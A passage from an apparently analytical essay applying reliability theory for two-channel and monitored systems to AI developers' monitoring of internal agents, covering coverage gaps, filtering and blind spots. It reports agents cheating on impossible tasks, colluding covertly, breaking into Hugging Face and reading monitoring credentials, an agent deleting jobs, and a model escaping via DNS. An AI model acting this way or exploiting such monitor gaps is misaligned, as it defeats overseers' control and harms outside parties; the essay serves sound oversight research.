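| A works on this demand | Safe | Safe |
| A fails on this demand | Safe, because B acts | Assume that B fails too |

Only the bottom right case can end in harm, so:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

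If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

This multiplication is sound because whether B has a fault is settled before any demand arrives. A hard demand cannot create a fault in B, so A's failure on that demand does not change the chance that B is imperfect. Hard demands do make an imperfect B more likely to fail alongside A, but the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The result may therefore be much too pessimistic, since a B with one obscure fault would usually still work when A fails.

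The argument requires A to fail for reasons unrelated to B's faults. An insider who searched B for faults could sabotage A only if he found one, and only when B would miss the sabotage. His chance of success would then not depend on how rarely A usually fails. It would still be no higher than the probability that B is imperfect, provided that B's stated use includes such attacks and that he cannot tamper with B.

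### When A runs the plant and B only watches

In an aircraft, the simple system often cannot take over from the complex one. It only raises an alarm, and something else has to respond. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby replace A's failure probability with its failure rate:

Rate of undetected failures ≤ (A's failure rate × P(B is imperfect)) + rate of undetected failures from shared parts

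If A fails once in 10 years and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the first term is one undetected failure in 10,000 years. But A and B may read the same sensor. If a bad sensor caused both to fail once in 1,000 years, this common-cause failure would account for ten-elevenths of the total.

### When doubts about A and B are linked

The theorem treats A's failure probability and the chance that B is imperfect as known numbers. An assessor has to estimate both, and a single discovery could raise both estimates. For example, if A fails in a test because its designers misunderstood the task, B's designers may have misunderstood it too.

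The effect can be large. Here an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the designers understood the task:

| | Probability | A's failure probability | Chance that B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers understood the task | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Designers misunderstood it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0109 | 0.059 | 0.0050 |

The assessor needs the average of the products, 0.0050, which is nearly eight times the 0.00064 obtained by multiplying the two averages.

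Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to put all the shared doubts into one number, C, and assume that if any of them is justified, both systems fail every time. The limit on the chance that both fail becomes:

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, based on a limit that UK nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. With 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Making A ten times smaller and B a hundred times smaller would only halve the total, because C would remain. They acknowledge that this could be a reason to distrust claims of extreme reliability. It could also mean that their treatment of C is too crude.

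Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, offer a way to do without C. The assessor states an upper bound on A's failure probability and another on B's chance of imperfection, with a confidence in each, then multiplies the bounds and adds the doubts. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that A's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, and 95 per cent confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 100, they can be at least 90 per cent confident that the pair's failure probability is below 1 in 10 million.

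The remaining 10 per cent can matter more than the claim. On the same two statements, the chance that both systems fail on the next demand could be as high as 5 per cent, because the two doubts might coincide and nothing limits how likely A and B would then be to fail. If the assessor is also certain that A fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 and that B's chance of imperfection is at most 1 in 10, the limit falls to about 5 in a million by Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula. They print 1 in 100,000, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A modest limit that the assessor is sure of can therefore be more useful than an ambitious one held with 95 per cent confidence.

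### A monitor that acts when it should not

In some systems a false alarm is dangerous too. Perfection against false alarms needs its own probability, and the same reasoning gives:

False alarm rate ≤ P(B is imperfect for false alarms) × B's false alarm rate if imperfect

The limit on false alarms does not depend on A's failure rate, because B can raise a false alarm at any time but can miss a failure only when A fails. In the aircraft example, the limit on missed failures was one in 10,000 years. If an imperfect B would raise ten false alarms a year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect in this way, the limit on false alarms is one in 100 years. False alarms could therefore be a hundred times as frequent as misses, and would then contribute as much risk even if each did only a hundredth of the damage.

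The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a perfect version of it would also have blanked the displays.

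Efforts to prevent false alarms can also cause misses. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer controlling the pumps could no longer send its commands. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

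### Learning from detections without a miss

Successful trials can raise the probability of perfection, but by how much depends on what the assessor thinks an imperfect monitor would be like. Let θ be the probability of perfection before the trials, m the miss rate if the monitor is imperfect, and n the number of detections without a miss. A perfect monitor is certain to produce this record, while an imperfect one does so with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of perfection:

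θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − m)ⁿ)

Starting from θ = 0.5:

| Detections without a miss | If imperfect, misses 1% | If imperfect, misses 0.1% | If imperfect, misses 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 | 0.95 |

A monitor that misses 1 per cent of events has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss, so a clean record is strong evidence against a miss rate that high. But a monitor that misses 0.1 per cent would get through 74 per cent of the time, so the same record is only weak evidence that a monitor is perfect.

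After 300 detections, the chance of missing the next event is between 4 and 5 in 10,000 in both of those cases, so an owner who cares only about that event can ignore the difference between them. In one case the monitor is probably perfect, while in the other it may well be imperfect but would rarely miss. The chance of no misses in 10,000 further events is about 95 per cent for the probably perfect monitor and about 57 per cent for the other.

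The result also depends on the prior probability that the monitor has no faults. With m at 1 per cent, 300 detections raise a prior of 0.1 to only 0.69, and a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the results. The trials also have to represent real events. A single miss reduces the probability to zero, because a perfect monitor would have detected the event.

### How little a cautious assessor can learn

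Assessors do not know exactly what percentage of events an imperfect monitor would miss. In principle they could assign a probability to every possible miss rate, but few people can do this convincingly. The City researchers therefore ask assessors for one or two statements about what they believe, then calculate with the least favourable set of beliefs that fits those statements.

Bishop and colleagues apply this to an argument they had met in safety assessments. An expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, and claims only 1 in 1,000 to be on the safe side. But the expert has not ruled out a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be about 1 in 100, ten times worse than the claim. Without other evidence, the expert would need to be about 99.9 per cent confident in the 1 in 100,000 figure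 to justify claiming 1 in 1,000. Successful trials help because they rule out a system that always fails.

The cautious approach gives a much more discouraging answer for perfection. Zhao and colleagues asked assessors for a prior probability of perfection and one further statement about how often an imperfect system might fail. In the worst case, even an endless run of successes does not raise confidence in perfection, because an imperfect system's failure probability could be so close to zero that it would pass any test.

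Rushby, by contrast, cites a finding that a long run without failures should shift belief towards perfection. The two findings are compatible. Someone who settles on a full set of beliefs beforehand, including some probability of perfection, will grow more confident of it as successes accumulate. The worst-case method chooses the least favourable beliefs again for each length of run, so no number of successes is enough to raise confidence. Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this by having assessors rule out unreasonable beliefs, which they insist must happen before anyone sees the test results.

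Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, take another route and give up strict perfection. They call a system "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is below some tiny value, ε, chosen so that it would probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor system that expects 100 demands, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives 99 per cent confidence of no failures. The two-channel limit becomes:

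ε × P(B is quasi-perfect) + P(A fails) × P(B is not quasi-perfect)

Tests can distinguish quasi-perfection from worse performance more easily than perfection from near-perfection, and for some inputs the resulting limits are less pessimistic. But ε has to be very small. If the figure for A is 1 in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is not quasi-perfect, an ε of 1 in a million gives a limit of about 1.1 in 100,000. An ε of 1 in 10,000 gives about 11 in 100,000, nearly all of it from ε.

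Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems, which gives the prior some basis in data if the systems are in fact similar. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives limits that allow for doubt about whether successive tests are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure. All three methods still need an assessor to supply some prior belief.

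### What a formal proof supports

If trials can do so little, most of the confidence in perfection has to come from the design. Littlewood and Rushby look for a channel simple enough for its designers to get right, a precise specification of the critical properties, and a formal mathematical proof, ideally checked by computer, that the program meets its specification. Unlike a trial, the proof covers every input the specification allows. Some tools can generate a monitor from a specification, which removes one opportunity for human error.

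Littlewood and Rushby consider a chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a monitor channel with a proof of correctness. The exact value depends on how much the proof covers. A proof about the abstract design leaves room for mistakes in the code, and one about the code may leave out the sensors. The proof tools may also have faults. If the final tests or analysis find any fault, Littlewood and Rushby would withdraw the claim and replace the channel entirely, whereas crack inspectors can miss one crack and still meet their standard.

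Even a flawless proof leaves three ways for a monitor to miss a real event:

- The specification may be wrong, as on Flight 903. A proof would have confirmed that the monitor treated high roll rates as bad data.
- The hardware may break. Littlewood and Rushby leave this out for simplicity, since they consider it better understood than design faults and a smaller contributor.
- The event may develop in a way that the specification does not cover, for example if a vessel is about to burst from corrosion while the monitor checks only its pressure.

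A probability of perfection can cover whether the program detects a pressure reading above 80 bar, but not whether every vessel about to burst has such a reading. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the match between a monitored property and the real event varies from case to case, so it has a reliability rather than a probability of perfection.

This mismatch can easily account for most of the miss probability. Suppose the specified property fails to reveal 1 real event in 100, the hardware is unavailable 1 time in 1,000, and the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The overall miss probability is then at most about 0.012. Proving the program perfect beyond all doubt would lower this bound only to about 0.011. Better sensors or a better choice of property would help far more. For a harder target, such as harmful behaviour by an AI agent, writing the specification may be the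 main obstacle.

### Objections to putting a number on perfection

A probability of 0.99 that a program has no faults describes what the assessor knows, so it is meaningful even though the program either has a fault or does not. The essay *Infinite Certainty* gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped but not looked at. The coin may already show heads while the person remains completely unsure. Bishop and colleagues recall a similar dispute from decades earlier, when some software experts held that reliability figures were meaningless because a program always fails in the same circumstances. Most now accept that the uncertainty is about when those circumstances will arise.

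The objection that nobody has the data is harder to answer. Assessors can check a failure probability by running the program on more demands, but a probability of imperfection refers to a population of programs that similar teams might have written, which exists only in a thought experiment. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they have little idea what values assessors would arrive at in practice.

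Rushby offers two interpretations of aircraft software's safety record and does not know which is right. In the first, the industry's checking process makes the chance of imperfection less than 1 in a billion, and this alone explains why no airliner had crashed because of software when he wrote. In the second, several lesser incidents suggest a failure rate of around 1 in 10 million, the checks reduce the chance of imperfection to only 1 in 10,000, and testing accounts for the rest of the reliability. The two estimates of the chance of imperfection differ by a factor of 100,000, so using either for a new monitor would be hard to defend.

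Zhao and colleagues reply that it may still be easier to believe that a system is perfect than that it is extremely reliable. Someone who claims one failure in a billion hours seems to accept that the system has faults but insist that they almost never cause a failure, while someone who claims perfection can point to a design simple enough to get right. This argument is persuasive for a device with a few dozen lines of logic, but much less so for one with 100,000.

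As with the detection probability of a hydrogen sensor, an assessor can work backwards from the required result to find the highest acceptable chance that B contains a fault. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, C is 1 in 100,000 and the plant needs 1 in 10,000 overall, that chance can be as high as 0.09. A reviewer then has to decide only whether B's chance of containing a fault is above about 1 in 11, which is much easier than deciding whether it is 0.01 or 0.001.

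## What AI developers know about their own monitors

An argument that a monitor might be perfect starts from a precise specification of what it must detect. AI developers have no such specification for harmful behaviour by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a command line. Most of the developers' monitors are also language models, and the evidence about how well they work comes from tests and incidents.

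Anthropic and OpenAI use AI agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train new models. An agent with that access could sabotage research or attack outside systems. One safeguard is offline monitoring, which means checking an agent's actions after it has taken them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the process. A second model, the monitor, reads transcripts of the agent's actions and flags the suspicious ones. Later filters can discard some of these flags. People then review the rest, judge whether the flagged actions are concerning and decide how to respond.

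The filters are necessary because there are so many transcripts. OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. If the total was 20 million and the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent, it would have raised 200,000 false alarms, or about 1,300 a day. Filters would have to remove most of these before anyone saw them, and they might also remove a real attack that looked like a false alarm.

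Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists offline monitoring as one layer alongside informal observation by staff who use the agents, checks on proposed code changes, and ordinary security monitoring.

### From a flag rate to a detection probability

Developers test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misbehaving agent might do. GovAI found that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged transcripts get through the filters to a human reviewer.

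An example with invented rates shows how much the other stages can matter:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Attacks left, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers the activity | 99% | 9,900 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 9,405 |
| The flag survives the filters | 90% | 8,465 |
| Reviewers escalate it | 90% | 7,618 |

The detection probability, p, is about 0.76, so the miss probability is about 0.24, nearly five times the 0.05 a developer would calculate from the flag rate alone. If the monitor flagged every attack it read, p would rise only to 0.80. Improving the filters and the reviewers to 99 per cent each would raise p to 0.92, but a developer who tested only the flagging stage wouldn't know that.

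A filter probably discards attacks that the monitor only just flags, so a survival rate measured on blatant attacks would be too high for subtle ones.

This calculation doesn't account for delay. If half of the escalations come too late to prevent the harm, the chance of preventing it falls to 0.38. Someone who reads a transcript the next day may still be in time to stop an agent that is slowly corrupting an experiment, but not one that deletes files.

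GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these three figures would give the 0.76 in the example. GovAI also wants companies to publish the delay between an attack and its detection, and to make synthetic attacks similar to those a real agent might attempt. Otherwise the results are weak evidence of how well a monitor detects real attacks, just as a trial on easily visible cracks is weak evidence of how well an inspection finds hidden ones.

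The false alarm rate should be on this list too, because a company could improve its other figures just by lowering its thresholds.

### Agreement with what employees noticed

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported as concerning, as well as other concerning interactions they had not reported. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

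Suppose agents misbehave in 100 transcripts, blatantly in 20 and subtly in 80. Employees notice and report ten of the blatant cases. The monitor flags all 20 blatant cases and 20 of the subtle ones. Both of OpenAI's statements would be true of this monitor, because it flagged everything the employees reported and 30 cases they missed, even though it missed 60 of the 100 cases.

The comparison is of limited use because employees' reports may not be a fair sample of all the misbehaviour. There is little reason to expect employees to notice subtle cases as often as blatant ones, since a person and a language model reading the same transcript will often find the same things suspicious.

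OpenAI also reported that no real conversation had triggered its highest severity level, which it reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims. This is reassuring only if the monitor can recognise scheming, because a monitor that can't would have produced the same record. OpenAI could test this by running synthetic attacks of that severity through the whole monitoring and review process without warning the reviewers.

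### How much activity the monitors cover

In March 2026 OpenAI put its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9 per cent, with the remainder mostly on custom or local setups. Anthropic's coverage varied much more. Its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, gives the share of internal traffic that its monitors check. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets out the figures:

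| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output from common agent setups, with extended reasoning | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

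These percentages do not translate directly into detection probabilities. If a system selects whole runs at a rate of 0.2 per cent, an agent that misbehaves in one run has a 1 in 500 chance of having that run selected. If the system selects individual calls at that rate, longer attacks are more likely to be sampled. At least one call would be selected about 18 per cent of the time for an attack spread over 100 calls, and about 86 per cent of the time for one spread over 1,000. But a monitor that reads only one call may miss the attack, since many steps look harmless by themselves.

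The filters pass about 50 transcripts a week to Anthropic's researchers for manual review. The blogger also reports that Anthropic acknowledges gaps in coverage and describes specific weaknesses only in an unredacted version of the report. In February and March, a staff member from METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

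Both of Anthropic's monitors are its own Claude models. One reads only what the agent wrote, while the other also reads what the agent was given, so they may catch different things. But models from the same developer may fail to notice the same things, so their misses may not be independent.

A test of one component is also easily mistaken for a test of the whole system. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company corrected the description of one test. The testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

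Monitors can also do badly on long transcripts. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on artificially lengthened transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, or very roughly 20,000 words, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. Lowering the alarm threshold does not solve this, because a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also flag most harmless runs. The result comes from a single task, so it may not hold for other tasks or for the monitors that developers use, but it is a good reason to report flag rates separately for short and long transcripts.

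METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its outside review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat.

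METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to contact one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI's staff recognised it |
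|---|---|---|
| Began leaving one another messages | 12 May | About 26 May |
| Took administrator control of an internal software store | 26 June | 5 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July |
| Gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | 19 July | 19 July |

OpenAI recognised its part in the breach a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the breach publicly. It found out indirectly, while investigating a 19 July alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation.

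### Missed, or not looking?

The breach is not evidence that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors would miss such an attack, because OpenAI had not applied them to the agents involved. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out while working, but they had focused on internal coding, and the agents were running in a research evaluation. OpenAI had also deliberately left out its production safeguards, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

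The 99.9 per cent coverage of coding traffic did not help here either. A security analyst would rate the company by its least protected path, as they would a nuclear site, and this kind of monitor apparently covered almost none of that path.

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring raised alarms before the breach. On 27 June a tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the store, a second alert led responders to the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

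An event tree would show that the monitor succeeded on 27 June but the response failed, much as in the Marshall oil spill. An internal team had also seen the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An analyst could therefore no longer treat the tool's failures as independent of the agents' actions, although this access does not prove that they interfered with the tool.

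The account of which monitors were running comes only from OpenAI. METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI conducted its investigation or check the claims in its report.

Monitoring very few runs might have been enough to notice this event. If OpenAI had selected 0.2 per cent of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the 1,200 agents on the message board would have been about 91 per cent. An agent working alone would have had a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. A monitor could therefore be very likely to discover a mass breakout but very unlikely to discover quiet sabotage by one agent, and a single figure for p would not show this difference.

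### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its most capable models. The company claims its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI's claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but it is weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI knew by then which transcripts were harmful, and it acknowledges that hindsight has improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless runs would have triggered the same alert.

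The time available to respond is more encouraging. After the rebuild, about 76 hours passed between the agents first reaching the internet and the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would probably have had to stop the evaluation, because they knew the activity was real.

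An hour would not always be enough. Once the agents could run their own code on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several clusters. A monitor that reads transcripts in daily batches could have missed that whole stage. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert, which would remove one human step from the process.

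Reviewing transcripts afterward is a difficult substitute for catching an attack early. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and had to use AI agents that it describes as often unreliable to read much of the material. It estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits.

### Gaps that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's incidents show that a monitor's coverage can fail without any alarm. In one, described in the blogger's commentary, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, and its offline monitoring did not cover it. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

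Another gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests did not run on traffic from outside contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged traffic. The detection probability on that channel was zero, regardless of the classifiers' test scores, and the missing flags looked the same as an absence of misuse.

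Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the stored conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 came from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those 62. The search is much better than nothing, but how reassuring it is depends on how likely Sonnet 5 was to miss a high-risk transcript.

In late July 2026, Anthropic discovered through extra monitoring that test machines it had believed to be offline had live internet access, and that its model Claude had gone beyond the fictional targets in several tests. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner had known about the faulty configuration until they looked at the runs more closely.

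Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It has also added a new classifier to higher-risk training environments, some of which remain paused. The sampling rates in the August risk report may therefore be out of date. But "most" is hard to use in a calculation, and GovAI's first recommendation would replace it with a percentage for each type of use.

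That percentage needs a reliable total. If a company counts only the agents that its logging system records, an unlogged agent is missing from both the monitored activity and the total, and coverage can appear to be 100 per cent. A better total would come from records that do not depend on the monitor, such as the computing time that all the company's models used. Comparing monitored activity with that total could have exposed the unlogged agents on Anthropic's cluster before one of them deleted anything.

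## What would justify assuming perfect monitoring of an AI system

Even a developer whose monitors covered all of its agents' activity would still have to show that they detect what they are meant to detect. The most ambitious claim would be that a monitor detects every event of some kind, X. In a risk assessment this means setting p to 1. A safety case would have to establish seven things first:

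| What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| X has a precise definition | A written rule that different people apply with the same result | A harmful event that the rule leaves out |
| The monitor observes every route to X | A map of all connections and permissions, and failed attempts by testers to find another route | One unmonitored tool, account or machine |
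| X is recognisable from what the monitor observes | An argument that X always leaves a distinctive record | A harmful and a harmless event with identical records |
| The monitor is correct | A formal proof, backed by tests | One missed event |
| The monitor does not fail together with the system it watches | Separate permissions and designs, and tests in which an agent tries to disable the monitor | An agent that can edit the log, or a blind spot that both share |
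| The response comes in time | Timed drills that staff do not expect | An attack that finishes before anyone can stop it |
| All this stays true after updates | A list of changes that trigger new tests | A change that nobody tested |

Small doubts about each of these add up. If an assessor is 99 per cent confident in each of the seven, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 93 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent overall, the assessor would need about 99.86 per cent confidence in each. Even then, the 99 per cent would be the probability that monitoring is perfect, and it would not justify setting p to 1, because a 1 per cent chance of a gap of unknown size would remain.

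### Templates for the argument

Engineers in other industries have standard ways to set out such an argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates cover autonomous systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving vehicles. A developer using them breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support or refute each one. Any claim made without justification counts as an assumption. A developer who enters p = 1 without justifying it has therefore assumed perfect detection, even if the document is called a safety case.

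A developer wants to detect harm, but can only test whether the monitor flags a list of specified behaviours. The templates from Bloomfield and colleagues require a separate "side claim" to justify replacing a property with requirements in this way, showing that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. For an AI monitor, completeness is likely to be the hardest to show.

Reasons to doubt a claim are called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as an attack that got past the monitor. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, for example if all the test attacks were crude. A long run of successful detections is good evidence that there is no obvious rebutting defeater, but it doesn't remove the undercutting one, because catching additional crude attacks would leave the same doubt.

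Adelard's template for a safety monitor combines recovery actions with three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. For an AI agent, an environment guard could check that the agent is still in the sandbox its developers tested. A health guard could check that transcripts are reaching the monitor, which might have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers. A behaviour guard could examine the agent's actions. The author also has to justify the combination, since three guards can each work as designed and still leave some failures uncovered.

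### Logging every outbound connection

Some claims of perfect monitoring are realistic. Suppose a developer claims to log every connection from a research cluster to the internet. All traffic has to pass through one gateway, a computer at the edge of the network, and the gateway writes a log entry before it forwards anything. If it cannot write the entry, it refuses the connection.

The gateway forwards a connection only after logging it, so an unlogged connection can pass through only if the gateway's program or hardware is faulty. An ordinary detector, by contrast, has to notice something that will happen anyway. The gateway's rule is simple enough for a formal proof, and engineers can also test it by filling the disk, cutting the power halfway through a write, or opening thousands of connections at once.

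A complete log of web connections could still miss messages sent through the domain name system (DNS). A program usually looks up a website's address through DNS before contacting the site, and it can hide messages in those lookups. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A safer definition of X would be any packet of data that leaves the cluster.

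Agents can also reach the internet through other programs. If a shared cache fetches web pages for an agent, the gateway will log the cache's connection but not which agent asked for it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends finding such gaps by attacking every service that a model could touch during training, including internet caches. OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that an agent can't alter them afterwards. The gateway's log would benefit from the same protection.

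With this evidence, a developer could reasonably claim that the gateway has a high probability of being perfect. Littlewood and Rushby put the chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for a monitor with a proof of correctness, and a short logging program seems a good candidate for that range.

But a complete log only records connections, and somebody still has to find the harmful ones. The developer could have the gateway raise an alert whenever an agent tries to reach an address outside an approved list. That rule is also precise enough for the developer to prove that the gateway follows it. The gateway would not flag an agent that uploads stolen files to an approved website, so the developer could assume perfect detection of unapproved connections but not of theft.

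### Recognising every harmful intention

A claim that a monitor recognises every harmful intention is much harder to support, partly because harmful intention is hard to define. When one of Anthropic's agents deleted other people's computing jobs, the company could not confirm whether the agent had meant to delete them. People who disagree about the intent in such a case cannot agree on whether a monitor should have flagged it.

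A model's harmful intention may also leave no trace in the record that a monitor reads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it plans to cheat is more monitorable than one that plans to cheat without writing it down. If the plan is unwritten and the model's actions look ordinary, the record of a harmful run may be identical to that of a harmless one, and no monitor that reads only the record can tell them apart, however capable it is. If this is true of 1 harmful run in 10, p cannot exceed 0.90 unless the monitor also flags the harmless runs that look the same.

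*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Baker and other OpenAI researchers, reports that monitoring the chain of thought works better in practical settings than monitoring actions alone. The researchers' tests also caught simple models trained to obscure their reasoning. However, the researchers warn that monitorability may be fragile under different training methods or data, or further increases in scale. OpenAI has since said that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. A detection probability measured on one model could therefore be too high for its successor.

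The monitor is usually a classifier trained on examples. It has no complete specification, so there is nothing for a formal proof to check it against. Developers can only test it and state a lower bound on p for attacks like the ones they used. That bound may not hold in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" tested.

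### Looking for what the monitor missed

Developers can learn more by checking activity that the monitor has cleared. OpenAI screens some of its models' activity with activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns inside the model. It still sends a random 5 per cent of the cleared activity for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

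Suppose a million pieces of activity pass the screen. Reviewers check 50,000 of them and find two harmful ones, which suggests the screen missed about 40. If the reviewers recognise only 80 per cent of harmful activity, the estimate rises to 50. If the reviewers find none in their sample, the screen could still have missed as many as about 60 harmful pieces that they would recognise, by the 3/n rule used for crack inspections.

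This method has the considerable advantage of measuring real activity instead of synthetic attacks, but it cannot reveal harm that the reviewers would also miss. At OpenAI, the next reviewer is another AI model, so the two stages may miss some of the same harm.

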